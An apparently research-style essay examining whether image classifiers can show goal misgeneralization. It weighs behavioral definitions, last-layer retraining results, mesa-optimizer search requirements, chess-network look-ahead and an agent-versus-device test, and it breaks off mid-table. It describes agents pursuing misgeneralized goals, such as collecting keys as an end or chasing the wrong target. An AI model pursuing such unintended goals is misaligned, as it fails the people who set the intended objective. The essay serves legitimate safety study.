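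Whether eight out of ten counts as doing the intended task well is a matter of judgment, and the answer depends on the photographs. If half the wolves and half the huskies stood in snow, the same classifier would score five out of ten on wolves and would clearly be inconsistent with the intended goal. Shah and colleagues accept this consequence. They attribute goals to a model in a particular setting and don't assume it has the same goal everywhere. It is less clear that the snow task is non-trivial, since a classifier could do well by checking whether the lower edge of the picture is pale.

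Capability is the harder requirement for the wolf classifier to meet. The only part of it that learned was a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features. Retraining that part on better photographs would mean learning the task from scratch, so the existing classifier would provide no head start. The older image network that supplied the features could be counted as part of the model, but that would help only if its early layers carried enough information to tell a wolf from a husky, which is uncertain.

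Two of the other cases fit the definition less well than they appear to in the table. The face classifier comes from a controversial attempt to predict criminality from photographs, which Shah and colleagues say they do not endorse. Critics suggested that the people labelled as non-criminals were smiling and the others frowning. If faces carry no information about criminality, no tuning could make the classifier detect criminals, so it lacks the capability that the definition requires.

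The pneumonia network has the opposite problem, because "detect the hospital" describes only one of the influences on its output. The network could still detect pneumonia when all the images came from one hospital, where a network whose only goal was to detect the hospital would have done no better than chance.

### What retraining the last layer brings out

Shah and colleagues credit all four classifiers with "image feature detection", a capability every image network has. Their definition is more demanding, because it requires that light tuning would make the classifier do the task its designers intended. Researchers have tested something very close to this on several of the datasets described earlier.

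Most of the layers in a network such as ResNet-50 turn a photograph into a list of 2,048 numbers, called features. The last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for each label. When the network mislabels a waterbird on land, the features may contain too little information about the bird, or the information may be there but the last layer gives more weight to the background.

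Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found a way to tell these explanations apart. They trained networks in the ordinary way, froze the features, threw away the last layer and trained a new one on a small dataset in which the misleading cue no longer predicted the label. For Waterbirds this took about 500 images. They also repeated the experiment with features from networks that had never seen an exception to the shortcut, such as a waterbird on land. The table gives accuracy on the worst group before and after retraining:

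| Task | Ordinary training: before | After | No exceptions in training: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | 74.9% | 92.9% | 31.9% | 89.9% |
| Blond hair | 46.9% | 88.3% | 21.7% | 89.0% |
| Contradictory sentences | 65.9% | 74.7% | 66.0% | 73.0% |
| Toxic comments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 8.4% | 66.5% |

On the two image tasks, the results are close to those of Sagawa and colleagues' worst-group training. The improvement is mostly smaller on the two text tasks, but in the last row, a language model that had misclassified almost all of one group of comments classified about two-thirds of that group correctly after a change to its final layer alone.

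Kirichenko and colleagues ran another experiment that is relevant to the definition, which compares tuning with learning from scratch. They trained every layer of a network from scratch on the same balanced bird images. Its accuracy on the worst group was 35.6%, compared with 93.1% when they retrained only the last layer of the existing network. For hair color, accuracy on the worst group was 77.8% from scratch and 88.3% with last-layer retraining. The existing networks had clearly already learned something useful for the intended task.

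Much of that head start on birds came from pretraining on ImageNet, however. ImageNet features alone, with a new last layer, reached 88.7% accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds. When Kirichenko and colleagues skipped the pretraining, retraining the last layer raised that accuracy only from 6.9% to 53.9%, but on hair color it raised accuracy from 39.8% to 85.0%.

Shah and colleagues' definition doesn't depend on where a capability came from, so the bird network with ImageNet training meets the requirement. The network without it probably doesn't. So two classifiers could learn from the same bird photographs and make the same kind of mistake on the same birds, but the mistake could be goal misgeneralization in only one of them.

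Later work found that retraining the last layer only partly corrects a network's reliance on a misleading correlation. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (Chew and Wang, 2026) used pictures that join a handwritten digit to a photograph of an object. The label depends on the object, but in training the digit is usually correlated with it. Chew and Wang replaced one half of a picture at a time and measured how much the network's output changed. The object accounted for 69.9% of the total effect after ordinary training, 81.6% after retraining of the last layer, and 95.6% in a network trained on data without the misleading correlation.

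Chew and Wang traced the gap to a step just before the last layer, where the network averages each feature over the whole picture. A single feature might respond to the digit in one place and the object in another, and averaging combines the two responses into one number. The last layer can change the weight on that number but can't separate the two responses. When the researchers replaced the averaging with a small module that learns which places in the picture to attend to, the object's share rose to 95.2%. When they trained the module to report the digit instead, the object's share fell to 6.1%, which shows that the frozen layers contained enough information for either task.

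So a classifier's capabilities depend on how much tuning counts as quick, which the definition doesn't specify. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained ResNet-50's last layer on repainted pictures like those of Geirhos and colleagues, the share of its answers that followed shape rose from about a fifth to about a third, well below the share reached by training the whole network on such pictures.

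### The coin agent under the same requirement

The definition also requires the coin agent to be capable of the intended task, getting the coin wherever it lies, which takes more than jumping and dodging. Shah and colleagues relied on the skills the agent visibly kept as evidence of this capability and did not tune the agent to test it.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, give some reason to doubt that it has this capability. They paired a coin agent with an expert, a second agent trained on levels with the coin in random places. A separate helper policy learned when to let the expert take over. A helper that received the game screen called on the expert in 11.4% of time steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. A helper that received only the first agent's internal features called on the expert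 in 6.1% of time steps with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent. This second helper seemed to respond to ledges, where the first agent was likely to jump badly or leap over a coin. Trinh and colleagues concluded that the agent's internal state "does not represent the coin at all".

That is a strong conclusion from indirect evidence. The helper did very well by detecting ledges, so information about the coin would have improved its performance little, even if the features contained some. A more direct test, similar to the last-layer experiments, would freeze the agent's features and train a simple classifier on them to predict where the coin is. Earlier tests of whether the agent sees the coin gave mixed results. Shah and colleagues' agent seemed to make no use of the coin, but it may have influenced Langosco and colleagues' agent.

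If Trinh and colleagues are right, the bird classifier is closer to its intended task than the coin agent in one important respect, because its features already distinguish the birds and it needs only a new set of weights. The coin agent would have to learn to detect the object it is supposed to collect. But it would not have to relearn how to jump and dodge, so tuning it might still be much faster than training from scratch. The available evidence doesn't settle this. Shah and colleagues found that an agent went for the coin anywhere in the level if its training levels had the coin at varying places in the last fifth, but they trained that agent from scratch.

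The remedies for agents and classifiers also depend on similar data. A new last layer helps only if the developers have correctly labelled examples in which the shortcut fails. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* similarly assumes that an agent's developers have a reliable reward in levels where the intended goal and its substitute lead to different behavior. The paper itself draws the parallel with research on spurious correlations and warns that real reward functions may be wrong in just these unusual situations.

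### When a mistake is coherent enough to be a goal

The remaining requirement is that the model's behavior fit some other task. Shah and colleagues tested this on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, without training it further. Their prompt contained ten sample conversations in which a computer works out expressions such as *x* + *y* − 3. Every sample had two unknowns, so the computer always asked two questions before it answered. They then gave Gopher expressions with zero to three unknowns.

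Gopher generally asked the right number of questions when there were one, two or three unknowns, but it also asked a question when there were none. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?", and when the user replied "6" it answered 8, even though the prompt described a computer that gives the value once it has the values of all the variables. Shah and colleagues describe the misgeneralized goal as asking the user at least one question before answering. The behavior was coherent, and Gopher could still do the arithmetic, apart from occasional slips.

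The experiment supports the claim that goal misgeneralization doesn't require reinforcement learning, since the only "training" was a set of examples in a prompt. It gives weaker support for including classifiers, because Gopher's question prompts a reply that becomes part of its next input. Within the conversation, Gopher is more like an agent than like a model that labels one photograph and stops.

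A similar attempt failed. Shah later recalled that the team suspected a language model shown how to summarize news articles might learn that summaries should state facts about the world, and then invent such facts when summarizing essays that contained none. The model did sometimes make things up, but on the whole its behavior was strange in various ways and did not look like competent pursuit of a different goal, so the researchers left it out of the paper. They do therefore exclude some failures, although Shah described this decision as based on an overall impression rather than a measurement.

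The same standard causes trouble for some well-known shortcut classifiers. In experiments by Kirichenko and colleagues, the ordinary Waterbirds network was right about three-quarters of the time even in its worst group, so "detect the background" describes it poorly. Its score for a picture was roughly the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The network uses both kinds of evidence but gives the background too much weight.

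A network that never saw an exception does not seem to follow the background more purely than one that did. Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the task, so that the network had to name the background and the bird was the misleading cue. Without exceptions, the two tasks should have the same training pictures with the same labels. On the worst group, the network scored 38.4% when tested on birds and 36.1% when tested on backgrounds. If it had learned simply to detect the background, it would have done very well on the second test. Its behavior is closer to the rules in the cow and camel example that combine the animal and the ground.

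Shah and colleagues could reply that a mixture of goals is also a goal. They say something similar about an agent that collects apples and picks up shields against monsters. After the monsters had gone, it still gathered too many shields, but not as many as it could have, and they placed its goal in the middle of a spectrum between the intended goal and the fully mistaken one. That reply would bring the Waterbirds network under the definition. It would also weaken the requirement that a model perform near-optimally on some other task, because some mixture of goals would fit almost any pattern of errors.

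Some classifiers meet the definition without this help. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a 7 or 9 in the bottom half. The label depended on the bottom digit, but in training each top digit always appeared with the same bottom digit. On test pictures that broke this pairing, the network used the top digit, and its accuracy on the worst group was 0%. Retraining only the last layer raised that accuracy to about 99%.

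Part of that capability was generic. A network trained only on the top digits reached about 92% on the bottom ones after the same retraining, presumably because features useful for one pair of digits are useful for another. The researchers had also reserved a fifth of the training data for balanced examples, which is arguably more than a small quantity. Even so, the network received correct labels, could do the intended task after light tuning, and instead did a different, easily named task almost perfectly. It satisfies the wide definition at least as clearly as the coin agent does, although it only chooses between two labels.

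## Whether every decision rule has an objective

The wide definition has to exclude trivial tasks, because an observer can always describe whatever a model does as its task. There is still a serious argument that every classifier has an objective in more than a figurative sense.

### The argument that a classifier maximizes something

A classifier doesn't usually produce a label directly. It computes a score for each possible label and returns the label with the highest score. If *s*(*x*, *y*) is the score that the model gives to label *y* for photograph *x*, its output is

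*f*(*x*) = the label *y* for which *s*(*x*, *y*) is largest.

So the classifier maximizes something, in the mathematical sense, for every photograph it receives, even one very different from its training data.

A classifier's scores are learned in training rather than written by hand. Suppose a cow classifier learns to give "cow" 1 point for a cow's outline and 3 points for green ground, and "camel" 1 point for a camel's outline and 3 points for sand. A cow on grass then scores 4 for "cow" and 0 for "camel". A cow on a beach scores 1 for "cow" and 3 for "camel", so the classifier answers "camel". On this description, the classifier still finds the highest-scoring label, just as it did in training, but its scores wrongly give more weight to the background than to the animal. The flight-booking program has the same form, and it seems natural to say that it learned the wrong preferences. An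 agent's policy network also typically scores each available action, and the agent acts on those scores, so if maximizing a learned score gives the coin agent a goal, the classifier has one too.

Two older ideas support this way of talking. The computer scientist John McCarthy argued in 1979 that people can reasonably ascribe beliefs even to a thermostat, such as the belief that the room is too cold. Dennett's intentional stance, which Shah and colleagues borrow, permits talk of beliefs and aims wherever it predicts behavior well. The classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow does well by this standard. Someone who hears that it looks for snow can predict its answer for a new photograph without knowing its weights, and can predict that adding snow under a husky will change the answer to "wolf".

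### An objective that fits anything

The trouble is that the same reasoning gives an objective to every function. Take any function *f* that assigns a label to each input, and define

*U*(*x*, *y*) = 1 if *y* = *f*(*x*), and 0 otherwise.

The function *f* scores 1, the maximum, on every input, so it maximizes *U*. This is true for any *f*. Suppose someone tosses a coin for each of 1,000 photographs and records "cow" for heads and "camel" for tails in a table. The table follows no rule, but it achieves without error the objective of returning exactly those labels for those photographs.

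Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) give the example of a bottle cap in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. The cap keeps water in the bottle because a person designed it to, and it isn't pursuing any objective itself. They accept that one can arguably assign an objective even to a cap or a brick, namely to behave just as it does, but they consider this "neither interesting nor useful" to know.

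The formula for a classifier's output doesn't avoid the problem, because *U* is itself a way of scoring labels. Every function from photographs to labels returns the highest-scoring label under some scoring, so fitting the formula doesn't distinguish a trained classifier from the table of coin tosses. A defender can answer that the classifier computes its scores, whereas an observer made up the table's scores afterwards. That difference is real, but it concerns what happens inside the two systems, so this answer gives up the claim that behavior alone is enough.

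Behavior doesn't determine the scores either. Doubling every score in the cow example leaves every label unchanged, and so does adding 10 points to both labels' scores whenever the photograph is dark. Two classifiers could therefore agree on every possible photograph while maximizing different quantities.

Dennett's standard holds up better. *U* can't be used to predict the classifier's answers, because working out *U* for a new photograph requires already knowing what *f* will answer, whereas "it looks for snow" does predict new answers. The intentional stance therefore separates the wolf classifier from the table. By this standard, the classifier has a goal because a short description predicts its behavior, not because it maximizes a score. But the standard is low. A person who knows that a thermostat switches on the heating below 20 degrees can predict its behavior without mentioning beliefs,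 and "answers 'wolf' if there is snow" predicts as much as "wants to find snow". Under the intentional stance, we can say the classifier has a goal, but this doesn't show that talk of goals adds anything to a plain statement of the learned rule.

### What happens to incompetence

If researchers can infer any objective that fits a model's behavior, every model has an objective and no model can fail at it. The agent that got stuck near the top of the map when its view was upside down would count as successful, because getting stuck there would be its objective. A cow classifier that gives haphazard answers because the camera lens is cracked would count as perfectly accurate, because its objective would be to give those answers to cracked-lens pictures. There would be no cases of capability misgeneralization, and "goal misgeneralization" would mean any failure under distribution shift.

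If competence is judged by the intended task, every loss of skill also counts as a wrong goal. A model that can't do the task behaves differently from one that does it well, so the objective that fits its behavior differs from the intended one.

Hubinger and colleagues call the objective that a system appears to optimize its behavioral objective. They suggest defining it more precisely as the objective that a perfect version of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behavior, would recover. But any such method needs an assumption about how behavior relates to the objective. If the assumption is that the model always chooses the option that best achieves its objective, an objective like *U* will always fit.

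If the method allows for mistakes, someone has to decide which outputs are mistakes and which reflect an unusual preference. For the cow classifier, that is the point in dispute. Restricting the method to behavior in training doesn't settle it, because the intended and unintended objectives both fit that behavior.

Shah and colleagues avoid this collapse by using judgment, as when they left out the language model that invented facts in its summaries. This is sensible for choosing examples, but it suggests that many failures lie on a spectrum between lost competence and a wrong goal.

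### Three quantities called "the objective"

The argument for implicit objectives is persuasive partly because "objective" can refer to three quantities. The table shows all three for the cow classifier, using the scores given above.

| Quantity | Where it comes from | Result for a cow on a beach |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Developers choose the formula | High, because the correct label is "cow" |
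| Output score | Training produces it | Highest for "camel" |
| Behavioral objective | An observer infers it from many outputs | "Classify the ground" fits the answer |

A common form of the training loss turns the scores into probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. Scores of 4 and 0 for a cow on grass give "cow" a probability of 98% and a loss of 0.02. Scores of 1 and 3 for a cow on a beach give "cow" a probability of 12% and a loss of 2.13. Calculating either loss requires the correct label. Training uses that label to minimize the loss, but the classifier doesn't receive it in ordinary use, so it can't be minimizing the loss then. Hubinger and colleagues make this distinction, pointing out that a system can be optimized to do something without itself optimizing for anything.

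The output score is available for every photograph, but the classifier can't do badly on it, because the program's last step is to return the top-scoring label. The score also may not express a preference. Training pushes the probabilities toward how often each label is correct, so the 88% for "camel" looks at least as much like a mistaken estimate as like a preference for answering "camel".

Of the three, only the behavioral objective refers to the ground. The training loss doesn't refer to grass, and the output score is just a number for each label. Someone who argues that the classifier must be pursuing grass because training minimized a loss and the output maximizes a score is confusing these quantities. "Classify the ground" is justified only if it accurately describes the classifier's behavior.

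### Counting only objectives that simplify

One possible fix is to count an objective only if it is simpler than a restatement of the model's rule. The table of coin tosses fails this test because recording 1,000 tosses of a fair coin takes about 1,000 bits, and no objective shortens the list. The coin agent passes because "get to the right-hand end" replaces a very long description of which move it makes at each obstacle.

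The cow classifier is an awkward case because its objective is no simpler than the rule it is supposed to explain. "Detect grass" is much shorter than a list of the network's weights, but so is the learned rule itself, "answer 'cow' if the ground is green". The comparison also depends on the vocabulary, since "grass" is a single word in English but a complicated pattern in pixels. A formal test that compares describing a system as an agent with describing it as a device belongs with the definitions that require action over time, where a goal has more behavior to summarize.

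### Requiring a search inside the model

Hubinger and colleagues propose a different solution. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside the system. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on the algorithm it runs, not its behavior. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Evan Hubinger called this a "very mechanistic" definition and mentioned Dennett's intentional stance as one alternative.

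The definition excludes the bottle cap and the table of coin tosses. A model that stores a separate answer for every input is not an optimizer, however good its answers are. Hubinger and colleagues also write that image classifiers are "not, in general" optimizers. If having a wrong goal means having a wrong internal objective, most image classifiers can't have a wrong goal.

Read literally, though, the definition is broader than this, because a classifier computes a score for every possible output and picks the highest, which looks like a search through a very small space. The best reason not to count this step as search is that it only compares scores the network has already computed together in one pass. The flight-booking program is harder to exclude because it compares flights by an explicit formula. The search requirement therefore divides models differently from the distinction between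 agents and non-agents.

Hubinger and colleagues also explain why training might produce an internal search in some tasks and not in others. Their toy model measures optimization power in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. Training has *P* bits to spend on an environment with *N* kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Building a model that performs *x* bits of search for itself costs *f*(*x*) bits, and training spreads the remainder over all *N* situations. The power available in each situation is then

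(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*.

The model can use all of its search in every situation, but the effort spent tuning it in advance is divided among the *N* kinds of situation, so search becomes more useful as *N* grows. Suppose for illustration that *P* is 1,000 and *f*(*x*) is 10*x*². With 20 kinds of situation, the best choice is 1 bit of search, which gives 50.5 bits per situation compared with 50 for no search. With 200 kinds, the best choice is 10 bits of search, which gives 10 bits per situation compared with 5 for no search.

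Photographs of cows vary, but the same few visual features identify the cow in nearly all of them, so they don't each need a different policy. If the toy model is roughly right, training is therefore unlikely to produce a cow classifier that uses search. Hubinger and colleagues warn that the toy model rests on many questionable assumptions. They also concede that it is unclear whether a system needs internal search to have a coherent objective, or whether search would be enough to give it one.

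### The red-seeking lander and the calculator

Critics of the search requirement gave an example in which a program seems to have a wrong goal without doing any search. The program learns to land a spacecraft in a simulator where the landing pad is always red, although pads are actually marked by the pair of flags around them. It learns three rules. If the red ground is to the left, it fires the left thruster at 45% and the right one at 50%. If the red ground is to the right, it swaps these settings, and if the red ground is directly below, it fires both at 35%. In use, the real pad is blue and a nearby crater is red, so the program steers competently into the crater.

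This program doesn't list or compare possible maneuvers, so it isn't an optimizer. Yet its failure closely resembles the coin agent's, and the coin agent may work in a similar way. It also resembles an example from Hubinger and colleagues, in which an agent trained in mazes with red doors later heads for other red objects. They present that agent as an optimizer with the wrong internal objective, but a list of cases could produce the same observable behavior.

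One defense of the requirement was that the lander does optimize, for an objective that depends on which case applies. On this view, an objective need not be smooth or uniform, and researchers can easily read and understand a fixed list of cases. The critics replied that one could also say a calculator maximizes the probability of displaying whatever its source code produces. This is true, but it adds no information beyond the source code, and an objective made up of special cases is no more informative.

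The critics have the stronger argument. The search requirement was attractive because it excluded trivial objectives, but this defense allows them again. If three cases about red ground amount to an objective, then so do two cases about the color of a field, and the cow classifier has an objective too. Defenders of the requirement can say that both the lander and the classifier have objectives, or that neither does, but they have no clear reason to treat the two differently.

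Another defense is that lists of cases may be enough to land a toy spacecraft, but a system probably needs search to be capable enough to do serious harm. The critics responded with a larger version of the lander, whose cases call subroutines that use search for tasks such as proving a theorem or finding the fastest route to Paris. The mistake is in the simple rule that decides which subroutine to run, so the system would apply powerful search to the wrong task even though search didn't cause the mistake. A tool that looked for a stored objective in such a system might find several sound ones and miss the faulty rule.

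Even if the defense is correct about danger, it only gives us a reason to worry less about the cow classifier than about a capable planner. It doesn't settle whether their failures are of the same kind.

### Whether a classifier could contain an agent

Even if a classifier as a whole pursues no goal, a part of it might. *Conditions under which misaligned subagents can (not) arise in classifiers* (2018) argues that this is very unlikely unless the classifier has to model interactions through time, either directly or in some subtask. The post defines an agent broadly, as a function that takes inputs and an internal state and returns an output and a new state. Under this definition, even plants and bacteria are agents, and memory is what sets agents apart.

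Memory improves performance only if earlier inputs contain information about what will come next or what to do next. This is true of understanding a video or a paragraph, but not of sorting unrelated photographs of animals. The post's example of a real risk is a model that predicts what people will do by simulating them very accurately. The simulated people would have aims of their own, which probably wouldn't include accurate prediction.

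One objection to this argument is that training could produce a solution that includes a memory even if the memory is useless for the task. A program that describes a goal and a method of searching for it can be shorter than one that spells out the solution in detail, so training that is biased toward short programs might produce an agent anyway. Another objection is that every task has solutions that contain agents. For example, a program could create an agent, have it label the photograph and return its answer.

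The post's author agreed that such solutions exist but thought training very unlikely to find them, since a function that does one thing should be easier to find than one that does two. The disagreement is therefore about the inductive bias of training. Hubinger and colleagues expect a preference for simple models to favor learned search and a limit on computing time to discourage it. An ordinary image network has such a limit because it performs a fixed number of steps for each photograph. These are hypotheses about training in general and are not based on measurements of image classifiers.

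A hidden agent isn't needed to explain why a classifier relies on the background. The wolf classifier's logistic regression is too simple to contain an agent, yet it relied on snow.

### Look-ahead in a network trained to predict chess moves

Chess provides some of the best evidence that a network can learn to look ahead without being programmed to. Hubinger and colleagues had guessed that a network trained to play chess well without a hand-written search would plausibly have to learn something like one internally. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines Leela Chess Zero, a strong engine that normally combines a neural network with a hand-written search, and studies the network with the search switched off.

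The network takes a board position and returns a probability for every legal move, so it is in effect a classifier whose labels are moves. Its training was also supervised, since it learned to reproduce the results of searches that an earlier network had guided. It reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess with a single pass through its 15 layers for each position.

Jenner and colleagues selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version didn't, reasoning that rules of thumb were less likely to explain success on these. In each puzzle, the player makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. The researchers changed each position slightly, for example by removing a piece, in a way that strongly affected the network's choice. They then copied the network's internal activity for one square from the changed position into its processing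 of the original. If the output shifted, the activity for that square had held information the network needed.

The square where the *third* move would land was unusually important. Interfering with it at layer 10 reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the first move's destination, which would matter in any case, interfering with the most important other square in each puzzle reduced the log-odds by only 0.55 on average.

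The researchers also found a component that carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, deleting the single number that controls this connection cut the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5. Deleting the component's other 4,095 numbers together had much less effect. A simple model trained on the network's internal activity identified the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of model trained on a network with random weights.

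Jenner and colleagues call this look-ahead rather than search, because they followed one line of play and didn't test whether the network compares several. Cruz (2025) reports in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one possible sequence of moves, though how it does this varies greatly with the position. This is closer to search, but search in the strict sense also requires a criterion inside the network for choosing among the sequences.

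Jenner and colleagues cite work by Johannes von Oswald and others, who found another kind of learned optimization in networks that learn to run a learning procedure, such as one for regression, on examples in their input. Fitting a regression means reducing an error, so these networks may come closer than the chess network to having an internal criterion. But researchers trained them for the purpose, on simple tasks.

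### When the network finds the move and doesn't play it

A follow-up study of the same chess network complicates the idea that internal search reveals a model's goal. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would choose if its processing stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the network would have chosen the winning move if stopped at an earlier layer, but its final output was a different move.

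The network still looked ahead in these puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests, they found the same patterns with somewhat smaller effects, and could read off the third move with up to 79% accuracy. A learned preference for safe play in the last layers seems to have overridden the solution. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the puzzles, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead. The researchers then adjusted the network's activity near the end of its processing so that it put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. This one adjustment recovered the winning move in 71.7% of the puzzles.

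Sandmann and colleagues also checked whether a faulty training signal could be the cause. They ran the search that generates the network's training targets on the same puzzles, and on average it gave 93.1% of its weight to the winning move. Positions like these had probably never come up in training, but if they had, the training targets would have been right.

This comes close to meeting the wide definition of goal misgeneralization, in a model that only maps a position to a move. The training signal was sound, and a light adjustment brought out the skill without retraining the network. The behavior also leaned toward a recognizable pattern of playing safe. It is less certain that "play safe" describes a task the network performed nearly optimally, since the researchers measured a shift in its preferences, not its success at safe play.

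This result complicates the search requirement. The network looked ahead and found the win, but other things it had learned determined the move it played. Anyone who found the look-ahead and assumed the network would follow it would have been wrong about thousands of positions. Finding an algorithm inside a model therefore does not establish what the whole model will do, one of the doubts Hubinger and colleagues raised about their own definition.

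The chess results show that a model can learn look-ahead, a form of internal search, from labelled examples. They are much weaker evidence about image classifiers. The chess network learned from the results of searches over future moves, and looking ahead helps a network reproduce those results. Jenner and colleagues also note that chess may favor look-ahead unusually strongly. A cow classifier has no future moves to consider, since its labels record only what is in each photograph. Under the search requirement, it would have no wrong goal unless it contained a search, no matter how consistently it relied on grass.

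## The definition that requires an agent acting over time

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by behavior, as Shah and colleagues do, so identifying it doesn't require looking inside the model. But they apply the definition only to policies trained with reinforcement learning. The policy learns to earn a reward *R*, the intended objective, and its environment then changes. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the policy now earns little of that reward because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward.

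"Capably" and "appears" are loose words, and some objective or other fits any behavior. Langosco and colleagues therefore add a statistical test.

### Agents and devices

The test comes from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which tries to formalize Dennett's contrast between explaining a system by its aims and explaining it by its mechanism. The paper calls a system a device if an observer describes it by a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent if the observer describes it by what it optimizes. An observer can describe any system either way, but one description may be simpler or predict better. For example, saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground is a poor description because it doesn't explain why the stone's path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case because the two descriptions are about equally simple.

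Langosco and colleagues apply this idea to a trajectory, written τ, which is the record of one run through an environment. They calculate how probable the trajectory is under each description:

*p*(τ | agent) = Σ *p*(τ | *R*) × η(*R*), summed over all candidate rewards *R*

*p*(τ | device) = Σ *p*(τ | *d*) × η(*d*), summed over all candidate devices *d*

The prior, η, is the weight an observer gives to each reward or device before seeing any behavior. For a device, *p*(τ | *d*) is the probability that running its rule in the environment produces the trajectory τ. For an agent, *p*(τ | *R*) is often set proportional to *e* raised to the reward the trajectory earns, so trajectories with higher reward are more likely, but the agent can still make mistakes.

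Under this definition, a policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the new environment and, on average over its trajectories there, *p*(τ | agent) is greater than *p*(τ | device). An objective that merely restates what one policy did no longer raises *p*(τ | agent) much. An observer who allowed such objectives would have to allow one for every other possible behavior too, so each would get only a tiny share of the prior.

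Langosco and colleagues tried the test on a 20-by-20 grid with walls, in which a system is supposed to reach a goal square. They generated four kinds of trajectory and measured how well each description fitted. Lower numbers in the middle columns mean a better fit.

| Trajectory | −log probability as an agent | −log probability as a device | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
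| Shortest path to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random moves from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Shortest path to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

In the second row, the trajectory is about 8 million times more probable under the agent description than under the device description. The system also misses the real goal, so this is goal misgeneralization. The system in the third row misses the goal too, but the device description fits it better, so it counts as a capability failure under the test.

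The researchers scripted all four behaviors, so this test checks only whether the formulas give sensible results and doesn't show anything about trained systems. The candidate devices were also at a disadvantage because they could detect only the type of square directly ahead, while the candidate agents had access to their row and column. And a "device" verdict can mean that neither description fits well. When Orseau and colleagues had a system move at random for 100 steps, they got a 92% probability that it was a device, although both descriptions predicted its moves badly.

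Langosco and colleagues did not run the test on the coin agent. They say that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. Their best-known example therefore relies on the informal version of the definition, and it isn't obvious what result the formal version would give. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, compared a trained coin agent with a program that ignores the screen and switches at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down. With the coin in random places, the trained agent got it in 59.13% of levels and the program in 55.50%. These figures don't measure how often each reached the end of the level, where the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters might make more difference. Still, a very simple device accounts for a good part of what the coin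 agent does.

### Why the definition is about reinforcement learning

Langosco and colleagues chose reinforcement learning because it treats the reward separately from the workings of the environment, which makes it easier to tell capability from goal. They could move the coin, for example, without changing the physics of jumping. A classification problem has only inputs and labels, so capability and goal are harder to separate.

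They illustrate the difficulty with adversarial examples, images altered so slightly that a person notices nothing but a network changes its answer. The same wrong answer could mean that the network broke down on an unusual input, which would be a lost capability, or that it responded reliably to faint patterns that did predict the labels in training, which would be an unintended rule.

Even in reinforcement learning, the separation exists in the environment but not necessarily in the policy. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* uses a two-part planner only to build intuition, then broadens its notion of goals to cover policies without such parts. The coin agent has no planner, and its network turns a screen directly into an action. Its skills and its supposed goal may be as entangled in the weights as the animal and the ground are in the cow classifier's.

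Some of Langosco and colleagues' other experiments come close to classification. In one, they trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then put it in mazes that contained a red line and a yellow gem. In the 102 runs where it didn't have to cross the line to reach the gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time. It followed color rather than shape, much as the image networks in the cat-and-elephant experiment followed texture rather than shape. The agent's route through the maze is evidence that it kept its skill, which an image network can't provide, but the error itself concerns which visual feature the network responds to.

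Another of their experiments has no counterpart in a classifier. An agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so looking for keys nearly always helped. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the run trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory display. It had learned to pursue keys as an end rather than as a means of opening chests, an error that is possible only where one action prepares for another.

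### The test applied to ten photographs

Neither formula involves time, so both also work for a list of photographs and labels. The following calculation is an illustration with made-up numbers.

Suppose the cow classifier labels ten photos where the animal and the background conflict, such as cows on sand and camels on grass. It goes by the background each time and gets all ten wrong, so its reward is low. Whether this is goal misgeneralization depends on whether the classifier counts as an agent.

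Suppose there are two candidate rewards, "match the animal" and "match the background", each with a prior of 1/2, and that the rewarded label earns 3 points and the other label earns none. Under the exponential rule, an agent picks the rewarded label with probability *e*³/(1 + *e*³), or about 0.953. An agent that pursues the background reward therefore gives all ten observed answers with probability 0.953¹⁰, or about 0.615, while an agent that pursues the animal reward almost never gives all ten. Averaged over the two rewards, *p*(τ | agent) is about 0.308.

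The value of *p*(τ | device) depends on which devices the observer allows. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to label ten photographs with two labels. If each way is a device and all are equally likely, *p*(τ | device) is about 0.001, because only one matches the classifier. If the only devices are a simple animal detector and a simple background detector, each with a prior of 1/2, it is 0.5.

| Candidate devices | *p*(τ) as an agent | *p*(τ) as a device | Probability of being an agent |
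|---|---|---|---|
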